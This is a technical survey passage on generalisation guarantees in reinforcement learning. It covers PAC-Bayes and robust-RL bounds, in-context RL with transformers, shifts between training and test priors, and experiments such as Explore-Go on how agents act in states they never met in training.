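Developers rarely consider every possible policy. A recurrent network with 1,000 adjustable weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent at most 2^32,000 policies, however long the histories it reads. If the total cost is at most 10 and training finds the network with the lowest empirical cost, about 4.4 million training environments are enough to keep its expected cost within 1 of the lowest that any such network can achieve. With a million weights, the number of environments rises to 4.4 billion. Neither figure depends on D or on the number of possible histories.

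PAC-Bayes bounds replace this count with a measure of how far training moves the policy. Before seeing the training environments, the developers fix a reference distribution μ over policies. (The literature calls μ a prior, but it has nothing to do with the prior over environments.) After training, they choose another distribution ρ and draw the policy they use from it. Zitouni and colleagues state the general inequality for independent examples. With environments as the examples, costs between 0 and b, and any γ > 0 fixed in advance, it becomes

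$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\rho}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\rho}\big[\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi)\big] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\mu)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,b^2}{8N}.$$

For b = 10, N = 10,000, a KL divergence of 50 and 95% confidence, the best γ gives a margin of 0.51. The divergence is 50 if μ and ρ are normal distributions with the same standard deviation, centred on a network's initial and final weights, and training has moved the weights ten standard deviations in total.

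In the slot machine example, if μ assigns probability 1/2 to the policy that tries both machines and keeps to the better one, choosing that policy gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7. A lookup table of exact payouts can fit the training pairs slightly better, but a sensibly chosen μ assigns any particular table a tiny probability, so choosing one gives a very large divergence. The bound is therefore better for the policy that also works on new pairs.

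Majumdar and co-authors have used PAC-Bayes bounds for robot policies in novel environments. Such a bound compares a policy's expected cost with its training cost, not with the cost of the Bayes-optimal policy. If the policy class contains no good policy, the bound still holds, but the upper limit it places on expected cost is high.

The 2019 bound by Wang, Zheng and colleagues for reparameterisable reinforcement learning also restricts the policies, but by requiring them to be smooth. In this setting, the policy and a set of outside random numbers together determine an episode. For a robot in an icy maze, some of these numbers would determine the maze's layout, and one number between 0 and 1 for each step would determine whether the robot slips if it drives forward. The distribution of the numbers doesn't depend on what the policy does, so each set corresponds to one photograph in supervised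 learning.

This approach requires that a small change in the policy's weights have a limited effect on the total cost. Policies that behave almost identically can then be counted as one candidate. The requirement can be hard to meet in long episodes, because a small difference at one step can lead to a larger one at the next. A difference that doubles at every step grows about a thousandfold in ten steps. But the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so this growth adds to the required number of environments instead of multiplying it by a thousand.

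### A PAC-Bayes bound for a single environment

The bound that Zitouni and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 assumes one fixed MDP. The training data are episodes collected with an earlier policy in that MDP, and the guarantee covers further episodes in the same MDP. It does not extend to new environments, although Zitouni and colleagues describe their aim as reliable performance in "unseen situations".

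The theorem handles the dependence between successive steps with the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the distribution of states hardly depends on where the episode started, and requires it to be finite. With m episodes, rewards of at most R_max and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, one recorded step h can influence the estimated return by at most γ^(h−1) R_max/m.

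Overlap matters here too, but between policies rather than environments. The method estimates a new policy's return from the old policy's episodes, weighting each episode by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Very large ratios would make the estimate unreliable, so the researchers cap them. Because rewards are never negative, a cap can only lower the estimated return. Poor overlap between the policies therefore weakens the guarantee without making it false.

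### Overlap in features instead of histories

In *representational transfer*, an agent first learns from several source tasks which features of a state matter, and uses these features to learn a new target task quickly. *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Song and colleagues, 2022) proves a guarantee for every target task that is suitably related to the sources. The guarantee needs a kind of overlap, but only between single transitions.

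They assume that all tasks share d features φ(s, a) of the current state and action, and that transition probabilities in task k have the form

$$P_k(s'\mid s,a) = \nu_k(s')^{\top}\varphi(s,a).$$

For example, a robot may move through rooms with the same floor plan but different wall colours. The features can then encode the robot's position and action and ignore the colours, which affect only its camera images.

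The target must also be a combination of the K sources, with weights α_k(s′) that may differ from one next state to another:

$$\nu_{\text{target}}(s') = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(s')\,\nu_k(s').$$

Any transition that is possible in the target is therefore possible in at least one source. This resembles coverage by the training mixture, but applies to one transition at a time. The constant ᾱ is the sum of each source's largest weight. If the target is a plain mixture of the sources, ᾱ = 1. If a next state is six times as likely in the target as in every source, ᾱ is at least 6, but this factor does not multiply from step to step as it can in D.

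A further condition is that in each source some policy explores all d features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret over m episodes of length H in the target is then of order

$$\bar\alpha\,H^2 d^{3/2}\sqrt{m}.$$

Apart from ᾱ, this is the same as the guarantee for an agent that knows the true features from the start. Regret here is relative to the best policy for the target, and the agent reduces it by learning over many episodes. Pre-training can require many simulator calls, because the bound on their number includes the seventh power of H and the fourth power of the number of actions.

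The method also needs simulators that can start from any state, because during training it takes a state from one source task and simulates the next step from there in another. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this requirement can't simply be dropped. If the learner can only run episodes from the beginning, there are families of tasks, with a maximum return of 1, in which it has at least a 1/2 probability of learning features so poor that any policy relying on them alone falls short of the optimal return by at least 1/2.

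In the counterexample, the source tasks share a hidden layout but no observations. A learner might label the left room "1" and the right room "2" when the walls are red, and the other way round when they are blue. Each labelling works perfectly in its own source task. In a target with both colours, the left room with red walls and the right room with blue walls have the same label, so the policy can't distinguish them. Starting one task's simulator from another task's states forces the learner to use consistent labels across tasks.

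Ordinary episodes are enough if every source can produce every observation with at least some minimum probability. That condition again requires raw states to overlap, and Agarwal and colleagues consider it too strong for most practical problems.

They tested both cases with five random seeds on a combination-lock task, in which the agent has to find the right action at each step. The table shows the average number of episodes an agent needed to solve the target.

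| Pre-training | Sources share observations | Each source has its own observations |
|---|---|---|
| All sources, starting from any state | 7,790 | 7,764 |
| All sources, ordinary episodes only | 8,006 | Not solved |
| One source only | Not solved | Not solved |
| None, but the true features are known | 7,048 | 7,336 |
| None | 181,450 | 85,000 |

Pre-training on several sources reduced the number of episodes more than tenfold. The figure of 181,450 is imprecise, since its standard deviation was about 148,000. The researchers built the tasks to satisfy the linear-combination condition, so the experiment doesn't show how often real tasks satisfy it.

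### Learning during the test

A policy that learns from scratch in the test environment needs no training environments at all. Tamar and colleagues point to a version of Q-learning that Jin and colleagues analysed in 2018. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the long-term cost of each action in each state, and this version also favours actions that it has rarely tried. In any MDP with episodes of H steps, its total regret after T steps is of order

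$$\sqrt{H^3\,|S||A|\,T}.$$

Here regret is relative to the best policy for the particular environment. The Bayes-optimal policy can't do better in any environment than that environment's best policy, so the same upper bound applies to regret as defined for the prior. The guarantee holds for every environment because all the data come from the environment where the policy has to perform.

In the serial-number mazes, training on other mazes is useless, but a policy that switches doors after a failure loses at most 1 in total, however many episodes it has. Most environments take much longer to learn. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, H³|S||A| is 400,000. If costs are at most 1 per step, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit falls below the maximum possible cost only after 400,000 steps, or 40,000 episodes in the same maze. It therefore guarantees nothing for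 a robot that has ten episodes.

Ideally, a policy would use its training in familiar environments and learn efficiently in the rest. Tamar and colleagues expect that a different regulariser, one that encourages efficient exploration, could achieve this when the test has several episodes, but they leave it as an open problem. Developers can already take the simpler step of running both the trained policy and the Q-learner in the 1,000 fresh mazes and keeping the better one. Comparing two candidates raises the margin from 0.39 to 0.43. Choosing between them protects developers if training has failed altogether, but not in the particular mazes where a generally good policy fails.

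### Average guarantees and guarantees for every environment

Most of these results limit only the average over the prior. Since costs are never negative, this also limits the cost in any single environment, but the limit is useful only if that environment is common. If a policy's expected total cost is 0.1, its cost in an environment that makes up a tenth of the prior is at most 1. For an environment that makes up a thousandth, the limit is 100, which is uninformative if the maximum cost is 10.

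| Condition used instead of overlap of histories | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| Finitely many histories, or a restricted class of policies | The average over the prior |
| Finitely many environments | The average over the prior |
| A smooth prior with few parameters | The average over the prior |
| A finite mixing time in one fixed MDP | New episodes in that MDP |
| Shared features, and target transitions that the sources cover | Every target that meets the conditions, over many episodes |
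| Many episodes in the test environment | Every environment |

The guarantees in the last two rows extend to individual environments because the policy collects data in the test environment. Neither gives a useful bound for the first episode, when the policy depends only on its training.

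## When the test environment comes from outside the training distribution

A test in 1,000 fresh mazes from the training generator is informative only if the robot will later work in mazes from that generator. Real buildings don't come from the generator, and developers may change it after training. If the training and test environments don't share a common prior, a low average cost in training limits the cost at test time only if some other assumption connects the two sets of environments.

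### Ratios between priors and ratios between histories

Write P for the training prior, as before, and Q for the distribution that supplies the test environments. The prior ratio C is the largest factor by which any environment is more likely under Q than under P. Because costs are never negative, C limits how much a policy's average cost can rise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim Q}[J_M(\pi)] = \sum_M Q(M)\,J_M(\pi) \;\le\; C\sum_M P(M)\,J_M(\pi) = C\,\mathcal{L}(\pi), \qquad C=\max_M\frac{Q(M)}{P(M)}.$$

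Suppose 10% of the training mazes and 40% of the test mazes are icy, and the generators are otherwise the same. Then C is 4, so a robot that averages a cost of 0.5 in training averages at most 2 at test time. The test average is exactly 2 if all the cost comes from icy mazes.

C compares how often two generators make the same maze, whereas the overlap constant D compares the histories that two mazes produce. Either can be infinite while the other is small. If the test generator makes only the training mazes with even serial numbers, C is 2 but D is still infinite. Now suppose a robot driving forward slips with probability 0.10 in every training maze and 0.11 in every test maze. No maze belongs to both groups, so C is infinite. But no transition is more than 1.1 times as likely in one group as in the other, so no ten-step history is more than 2.6 times as likely.

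One finite ratio is enough to carry an average cost from training to test. If D covers the test environments as well as the training environments, then for every policy and history

$$\sum_M Q(M)\,P(h\mid M;\pi) \;\le\; \min(C,D)\,\sum_M P(M)\,P(h\mid M;\pi).$$

Costs are part of the history, so the average cost rises by at most the same factor.

The same inequality doesn't hold for regret relative to the Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose the target is on the left in half of the training mazes and on the right in the other half, the robot can't tell which, and a wrong turn costs 1. Every policy has an average cost of 0.5 in training, so a policy that always turns right has zero regret. If the target is on the left in 90% of the test mazes, C is 1.8 and this policy's average cost is 0.9, the most the inequality allows. Always turning left would have an average cost of 0.1, so the regret in testing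 is 0.8, while C times the training regret is still 0. The argument does work for regret relative to the best policy for each separate environment, because that regret is never negative.

### In-context reinforcement learning

A bound of this form exists for in-context reinforcement learning, in which a transformer learns a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee et al., 2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). For each training environment, the developers supply some recorded steps, a query state and the best action in that state, and the network learns to predict that action from the steps and the state. In a test environment, DPT starts with no records, acts on its own predictions, and adds each completed episode to its input.

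Lee and colleagues prove that a network that has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly behaves exactly like posterior sampling, which acts on a guess drawn from the posterior. The proof changes the method slightly by also showing the network the states and actions of the current episode, so that it keeps to one guess for the whole episode instead of a new one at every step.

Posterior sampling has a known regret bound when the environments come from the prior that it uses. Regret here is relative to the best policy for each environment, so a different test distribution multiplies the bound by C. For K episodes of H steps, with expected rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the expected regret is at most of order

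$$C\,H^{3/2}\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,K},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, and ignoring constants too, this falls below the largest possible regret only after 400,000 × C² episodes. If C = 4, that is 6.4 million. The corresponding figure for Q-learning, which uses no training environments, was 40,000, so this bound alone gives no reason to pretrain.

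Pretraining has a provable advantage when the environments share structure. Suppose there is only one state, and the expected reward of every action depends linearly on the same d unknown parameters. If the test prior equals the training prior, the regret of DPT over K steps is of order d√K, even if the algorithm that collected its training data did not use the linear structure. The usual bound for an algorithm that does not use this structure is of order √(|A|K). With ten parameters and 10,000 actions, DPT's bound is ten times smaller.

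D doesn't appear in these bounds because the theorem assumes perfect predictions after every history, including histories that were extremely rare in pretraining. Lee and colleagues support this assumption by showing that the prediction error of the best-fitting network approaches zero as the training data grow. But this error is averaged over the pretraining histories, and Suwandi's examples show how large the error can still be on the histories that arise at test time.

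*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) analyses the case of finite data, which again involves a ratio between distributions over histories. One distribution comes from the context algorithm, which chooses the actions in the recorded data, and the other from the expert algorithm, which supplies the actions that the network learns to predict. The amount of data required grows with this ratio. If the context algorithm picks one of four actions at random and the expert always picks a particular one, the ratio after ten steps is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

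The ratio is 1 if a single algorithm plays both roles. Wang and colleagues point out in their paper on OMGPT that, in that case, the theory shows only that the transformer learns to imitate that algorithm. It can't explain how a transformer could do better.

Their own bound holds for every environment in a bounded set if the training prior is uniform over that set. Another prior would multiply the bound by a factor proportional to the largest likelihood ratio between two environments in the set. They describe this factor as the effort needed to correct a wrong prior. It replaces C when the guarantee has to cover each environment instead of an average over Q.

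The theory of OMGPT also shows that a policy can explore too little, a problem that no ratio between priors measures. When actions are continuous, as prices are, a network trained to minimise squared error predicts the posterior average of the best price. Wang and colleagues construct a pricing problem in which a perfect predictor of this kind never explores enough, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps T. Small prediction errors can help by making the prices vary. In one example with d-dimensional market data, random errors of order T^(−1/4) reduce the regret to order d√T in every environment.

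A finite C is sufficient for these guarantees, but a policy can perform well without one. Lee and colleagues tested DPT in a 10 × 10 room with a hidden goal, using 20 goal positions that had zero probability in pretraining, so C is infinite. DPT received records of random behaviour with an average total reward of 1.1, and then earned 61.5 on average. When the records included a step onto the goal, it went straight there. The rule of going to the recorded goal also works outside the training set, like the odd–even rule for serial numbers.

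### Total variation between the priors

One new kind of maze makes C infinite, however rarely it occurs. The total variation distance between P and Q avoids this problem. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of environments, which equals half the sum of |Q(M) − P(M)| over all environments. If the total cost lies between 0 and b, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim Q}[J_M(\pi)] \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\pi) + b\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

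As with the L1 bound for a smooth prior, the average cost can rise only because some probability moves to other environments. Here, the share that moves is TV(P, Q).

Suppose the test generator matches the training generator, except that it adds a moving bridge, which never occurred in training, to 2% of mazes. Then C is infinite, but the total variation distance is only 0.02. If the cost per maze lies between 0 and 10 and the robot averaged 1.5 in training, its average at test time is at most 1.5 + 10 × 0.02 = 1.7. The robot could still fail in every maze with a bridge, at a cost of 10 each time.

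C gives the tighter bound when the test generator concentrates on mazes that were already common in training. If half of the training mazes and all of the test mazes are icy, C is 2 and the total variation distance is 0.5. For a training average of 0.1, the upper bound on the test average is then 0.2 using C and 5.1 using total variation.

A single formula combines the two approaches. For any c, split the environments into those at most c times as likely under Q as under P, and the rest. Applying the ratio to the former and charging the maximum cost for the latter gives

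$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim Q}[J_M(\pi)] \;\le\; c\,\mathcal{L}(\pi) + b\cdot Q\!\left(\frac{Q(M)}{P(M)}>c\right).$$

Setting c = 0.98 in the bridge example gives a limit of 1.67, and setting c = 2 in the icy example gives 0.2. Developers therefore don't need a finite ratio for every environment if they can show that environments with a large ratio are rare at test time.

### Planning with the wrong prior

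The bounds so far compare one policy's performance under P and Q. When the true distribution is Q, a learner that uses a Bayes-optimal policy for P loses at most 2b·TV(P, Q) relative to a Bayes-optimal policy for Q. This bound is 0.4 in the bridge example.

Methods that only approximate Bayes-optimal planning can be more sensitive. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards, as in the slot machine example. They compared Thompson sampling, which is posterior sampling for bandits, under the right and the wrong prior. If the average rewards of any two actions differ by at most B, the wrong prior reduces the total reward over H steps by at most

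$$2H^2\,B\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The H² factor arises because mistakes affect later choices. At any step, the two versions of the algorithm choose differently with probability at most 2·TV(P, Q). After that, they have seen different data and may lose up to B at every remaining step. Summing over the steps gives order H². Simchowitz and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that, for the least favourable priors, the upper bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

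With B = 1, ten steps and a total variation distance of 0.02, Thompson sampling can lose at most 4, and exact Bayes-optimal planning at most 0.4. With more than 25 steps, the limit for Thompson sampling exceeds the largest possible loss.

Over very long runs, a learner whose prior gives the true environment some positive probability can correct its beliefs from data. Simchowitz and colleagues study tasks that end too soon for this, such as recommending articles on a news site to a new visitor who leaves after only a few recommendations.

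Not every method that uses a prior has a guarantee of this kind. For example, if an algorithm chooses a certain action whenever the prior gives any probability to that action being the best, an arbitrarily small change in the prior can change every choice. The proof excludes such algorithms by requiring that a small change in the posterior cause only a small change in the action probabilities. For algorithms that base each choice on n samples from the posterior, the limit on the loss is n times larger.

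### Differences between two single environments

If the robot trains in one simulator and works in one building, C is infinite and the total variation distance between the priors is 1, even if the simulator is almost perfect. Both measures fail in this case, so any useful comparison has to be between the transitions of the two environments.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove such a bound for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. For a true environment M and a model M̂ with the same costs,

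$$\big|J_M(\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{range}_{t+1}\cdot \mathrm{TV}_t\,\big].$$

Here TV_t is the total variation distance between the two predictions of the next state, and range_{t+1} is the difference between the largest and smallest expected remaining cost in the model. The expectation is over the states and actions the policy encounters in the true environment. Suppose an episode has ten steps, each costing at most 1, and the transition probabilities always differ by 0.02 in total variation. The two expected costs then differ by at most 0.02 × (9 + 8 + … + 0) = 0.9.

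This bound uses total variation distance instead of a ratio. If the building has an opening where the simulator has a wall, the ratio there is infinite, but the total variation distance is 1. The bound weights that distance by how often the policy drives into the opening.

An error of 0.9 can still be too large for choosing between two policies. It applies to each of them, so the developers need a predicted improvement of more than 1.8 before switching to a policy that looks better in the simulator. Zhu and colleagues apply this rule to agents, which change their behaviour only if the predicted gain exceeds a proven limit on the model's error, and otherwise collect more data to check the model.

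### Robust reinforcement learning and support shift

Developers who don't know how the building will differ from the simulator can use robust reinforcement learning, which aims to prepare a policy for every building that differs from the simulator by at most a set amount. For each state and action, the developers allow any next-state distribution within total variation distance ρ of the simulator's. They then look for the policy whose worst-case expected reward across the allowed environments is highest.

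The distance now applies to every transition, so its effects accumulate. With ρ = 0.02, the worst environment can have a 2% chance of sending the robot off course at each step, or about a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 steps. By contrast, a total variation distance of 0.02 between priors affects only 2% of environments, however long the episodes are.

A learner that can interact only with the training environment may never see the states that matter most in the worst-case environment. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call this the "curse of support shift" in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*. They demonstrate it with two training environments with the same two states, good and bad. A robot starts in the good state, has three steps, and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the good state.

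In both training environments, a robot in the good state always stays there. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The environments differ only in which action has probability p. Since the robot never enters the bad state in training, it cannot learn which environment it is in, however long it trains.

The worst nearby environment moves the robot from the good state to the bad state with probability ρ at the first step. The robot then has one chance to return before the last reward. Choosing the worse action reduces its expected reward by ρ(p − q). Whatever the learner does, its choice is wrong at least half the time in one of the two environments, so its total loss over K episodes can be as large as

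$$\tfrac12\,\rho\,(p-q)\,K.$$

With ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the total loss is 40 after 1,000 episodes and 40,000 after a million, so the average loss per episode stays at 0.04 no matter how much the robot trains. The argument is the same as for the two tables of serial numbers, but here a single unreachable state is enough. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes and obtain a lower bound of order ρHK.

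Giving every state a positive probability in training doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the robot moves from the good to the bad state with probability 2^(−H) at each step of training. With H = 30 steps per episode, this happens about once in 36 million episodes. In the worst nearby environment, the same transition has a probability of about ρ. The ratio of the two probabilities is finite, but with ρ = 0.1 it is about 100 million for this one step.

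The missing data are the only obstacle. A simulator that can start from any state would let the developers place the robot in the bad state and try both actions. Earlier work showed that robust learning is possible with such a simulator, or with recorded data that cover the relevant states well.

### Why a fail state makes learning possible

Lu and colleagues show that learning from ordinary episodes becomes possible if, in some state, even the best policy has an expected reward of zero in the worst environment. The simplest case is a fail state, which gives no reward and which the agent can't leave. In their inventory example, a business enters such a state when its unfilled orders exceed a set limit.

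In the example with two states, the worst environment sent the robot to the bad state because nothing was worse. Adding a fail state, which is worse still, helps because the worst environment then sends the robot there instead, and the robot's choice of action in the bad state no longer affects its worst-case reward.

In general, the worst environment moves a probability of ρ from the most valuable next states to the fail state. Suppose the training environment leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 and a state worth 4. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case probabilities are 0.4 for the better state, 0.5 for the other and 0.1 for failure, which gives an expected value of 6. If the robot doesn't fail, each next state is at most 1/(1 − ρ), or 1.11, times as likely as in training. The calculation therefore involves only states that training could reach, apart from the fail state, where the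 choice of action makes no difference.

This factor of 1/(1 − ρ) replaces the one-step ratio q. It could still compound from step to step, as q does in D, but the probability of not having failed is multiplied by 1 − ρ at each step, which cancels it exactly. For any policy, the probability of reaching a given non-fail state in the worst case is therefore never higher than in training, and the effective overlap constant is 1.

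With this assumption, the number of training episodes needed to come within ε of the best worst-case reward is of order

$$\min\{H,\,1/\rho\}\;\frac{H^2|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten steps, 100 states, four actions and ε = 1, this is about 400,000 episodes for ρ = 0.1, the same as for ordinary learning with ρ = 0. For ρ = 0.5 it is only 80,000. Preparing for larger changes takes less data because the robot is likely to fail early in the worst environment, so later steps matter less.

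The guarantee covers a building that sends the robot to the bad state only because the worst-case calculation already includes something at least as bad. It doesn't ensure that the robot will act sensibly in unfamiliar states. Developers whose problem has no fail state could add an imaginary one to the model. The resulting worst-case reward would still be a valid lower limit for the original problem, but the policy that maximises it might be too cautious, or poorly prepared for the changes that can really happen.

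### Changing the definition of a nearby environment

In *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) try to remove structural assumptions such as fail states. Their algorithm, RVI-f, also learns only from episodes in the training environment, but they measure the distance between transitions with the chi-square or KL divergence instead of total variation. Both divergences are infinite if a transition is possible in the test environment but impossible in training, so a test environment with such a transition never counts as nearby.

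The choice of distance also affects how common a rare transition can become. The table shows the highest probability that a one-in-a-million transition can reach within a radius of 0.1. (The same radius doesn't represent an equally large change under all three measures.)

| Measure of distance | Highest probability in a nearby environment |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 10% |
| KL divergence | 1.2% |
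| Chi-square divergence | 0.03% |

For the chi-square divergence with radius σ, the number of steps needed to come within ε of the best worst-case reward is of order

$$\frac{H^5(1+\sigma)\,|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor 1 + σ replaces the overlap constant. It limits the average ratio between test and training probabilities for a single transition, not the largest. In the table, the rare transition becomes about 300 times as likely in the test environment, but the bound contains only a factor of 1.1. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

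For the KL divergence, 1/P_min replaces the overlap constant, where P_min is the smallest positive transition probability that the best robust policy encounters in training. This factor also appears in the lower bound, so rare transitions make learning harder here, although Ghosh, Atia and Wang describe both divergences as unaffected by rarely visited states. Their upper bound also contains a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ for episodes of H = 10 steps. The lower bound has no such factor, so it remains unclear how hard learning is for long episodes.

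RVI-f needs no fail state only because its definition of a nearby environment excludes support shift. A building with an opening where the simulator has a wall is outside the allowed set for any radius, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Developers who expect such differences still need a fail state, a simulator that can start from any state, or some other knowledge about the building.

### Several agents learning together

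Removing support shift may not be enough to make learning cheap when several agents act at once. Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, study agents that each prepare for their own worst nearby environment. Regret here measures how much any agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. With support shift, there are problems in which the regret of every algorithm is at least of order

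$$K\,\min\{H,\;A_1A_2\cdots A_m\},$$

where A_i is the number of actions available to agent i. As with a single agent, the average regret per episode doesn't shrink with more training.

In a separate example without support shift, Farhat and colleagues prove a lower bound of order

$$\sqrt{K\,A_1A_2\cdots A_m}.$$

The average regret per episode can now approach zero, since √K grows more slowly than K. But the difficulty now comes from the product of the action counts instead of the overlap constant, and this product grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with four actions each have about a million joint actions. Ignoring constants, bringing the average regret below 0.1 would take at least 100 million episodes, even though training can reach every state that matters in the test environment.

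## How trained agents behave in states they never met in training

A robot that drives through an opening its training simulators never had must still act on the other side. Its policy is usually a neural network, which gives action probabilities for any input. The training objective doesn't determine those probabilities in states the robot never met in training. In experiments, trained networks often act competently in such states, though sometimes towards the wrong goal, and some of their failures follow recognisable patterns.

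### Reachable and unreachable states

In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023) call a state reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it with positive probability from at least one starting state used in training. All other states are unreachable. A state can be reachable even if the trained policy never visits it. For example, a robot that has learned to drive straight to its target may never enter a side corridor, but the corridor is still reachable because other actions would take the robot there.

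One example is Four Rooms, a small grid of four rooms connected by doorways. The agent sees the whole grid, including the goal and its own position and direction. It can move and turn, but it can't move the doorways or the goal. A state is therefore reachable only if its doorways and goal both match those of some training context. An agent that starts in a new layout stays in unreachable states for the whole episode.

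Unreachable test contexts can still come from the training distribution. If the same generator places doorways at random for training and testing, the prior ratio C is 1, but many test layouts may be new. Two different layouts share no histories, so D is infinite.

A policy that acts optimally in every reachable state is also optimal in every test context that starts in one, so developers can in principle solve these contexts by covering all the reachable states in training. No amount of coverage gives such a guarantee for unreachable contexts. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explore-Go* that a policy can react correctly in every reachable state and still be arbitrarily bad in the others.

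### A background colour that predicts the right action

A later version of the Explore-Go paper, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, uses a cross-shaped world to illustrate one way an agent can fail. The agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. From the end of an arm, it can also jump to the end of a neighbouring arm. Each of the four training contexts has a different starting arm and background colour.

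In the training context with a blue background, the agent starts at the top and has to move down. On the direct route, the rule "if the background is blue, move down" works exactly as well as "if the goal is below, move down". The researchers trained agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns mainly from episodes of the current policy, and tested them on a white background. Across 100 independent training runs, the agents learned the training contexts almost perfectly but did not reliably reach the goal on the white background.

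Explore-Go changes where the training episodes begin. The agent first explores for a random number of steps, at most eight in this experiment, ignoring reward. The algorithm then treats the agent's current state as the start of the episode and trains only on what follows. The agent now encounters the blue background in every arm, so the colour no longer predicts the right action. Agents trained this way learned more slowly but reached similar training performance and did significantly better on the white background.

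The paper compares this to data augmentation, in which developers train a network on altered copies of their data, such as recoloured images, so that it learns to ignore the alterations. Here the altered copies come from the environment.

White remains unreachable under Explore-Go, so any overlap constant that was infinite stays infinite. The extra training states help because the colour rule fails on them. A policy could still memorise the right action for each combination of position and colour in training, and then choose the wrong action on white. The improvement therefore depends on which of the policies that succeed in training the network tends to learn.

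### More varied training data

In 2023, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer tested whether wider coverage of reachable states also helps in unreachable ones. They trained DQN agents from 40 starting states in Four Rooms. DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past steps. Each agent began by acting at random and gradually shifted to its own policy. This shift took the first 50,000 training steps for some agents and up to all 500,000 for others. The buffer kept every step, so longer exploration produced more varied training data.

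The agents were tested on two sets of 40 starting states. The reachable set had the same doorways and goals as in training but new positions and directions for the agent. The unreachable set differed from it only in its doorway layouts, which had not occurred in training. Across 100 seeds, longer exploration hardly affected performance in training but improved it on both test sets. The policy was also optimal in a larger share of the reachable states.

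How the algorithm samples the buffer also affects test performance. In runs of a million steps, test performance began to decline after 500,000 steps, when exploration had ended and an increasing share of the buffer came from the agent's usual routes. Sampling all recorded state-action pairs with equal frequency prevented the decline. Agents trained this way did better than the others on every measure except training performance, so choosing between the two methods by training score would have selected the worse one.

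Weltevrede and colleagues looked for the source of the improvement by freezing the early layers of trained networks, replacing the later ones with a single new layer, and retraining only that layer on data from direct routes to the goal. The networks quickly recovered their earlier test performance, and those from agents that had explored for longer still performed better. Exploration had therefore changed how the early layers represented a state, and this representation remained useful in layouts the agent had never encountered.

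### Value estimates that no data have corrected

Exploration can also make an agent's estimates less accurate. DQN estimates Q(s, a), the expected future reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It adjusts each estimate towards a target based on the next state s′:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here r is the reward for the step and γ is a discount factor, which is 0.99 in the Four Rooms experiments. The target relies on another estimate, which may be wrong.

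Reaching the goal in Four Rooms earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0, so no true value exceeds 1. Suppose a random detour takes the agent to a state where it has never tried turning left, and the network estimates a value of 1.4 for turning left there. The training target for the step that led there is then about 1.39, so training moves that step's estimate towards an impossible value. The agent gets direct evidence to correct the error only if it turns left in that state, and it can never get such evidence for states that are unreachable during training.

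The later Explore-Go paper measured this effect in Four Rooms with 200 training contexts, 200 unreachable test contexts and 20 seeds. Adding a small fraction of random transitions to DQN's buffer left training performance almost unchanged and slightly improved test performance, even though it increased the average value error across all states in the training contexts.

Explore-Go improved test performance further, and its value error was low. After the exploratory steps, the agent follows its own policy, with its usual exploration, until the episode ends, so it observes the results of the actions whose values it is estimating.

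In 2023, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu proposed a different method, in which parallel copies of an agent explore to different degrees throughout training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* tested that component separately. This exploration scheme covered more of the possible state-action pairs than Explore-Go did, but it had a much larger value error and did worse in the test contexts. Increasing exploration in ordinary DQN had a similar result.

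These methods differ in more than their value errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, as the researchers acknowledge. A closer comparison used Explore-Go with and without the exploratory steps in its training data. Including those steps raised the value error and reduced test performance. This result supports the explanation, although including the steps also changed the mix of states the agent trained on.

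The researchers also tried Explore-Go in ViZDoom, where the agent searches a labyrinth for a green vest using only first-person images. They tested it on Finger Turn and Reacher too, which are simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite in which part of the body has to reach a target location.

| Task and observations | Training contexts | Seeds | Effect of Explore-Go on test performance |
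|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms, full view of the grid | 200 | 20 | Clear improvement with both DQN and PPO |
| ViZDoom, first-person images | Four goal positions | 20 | Clear improvement |
| Finger Turn and Reacher, short list of measurements | 5 | 30 | Slight improvement, of doubtful significance |
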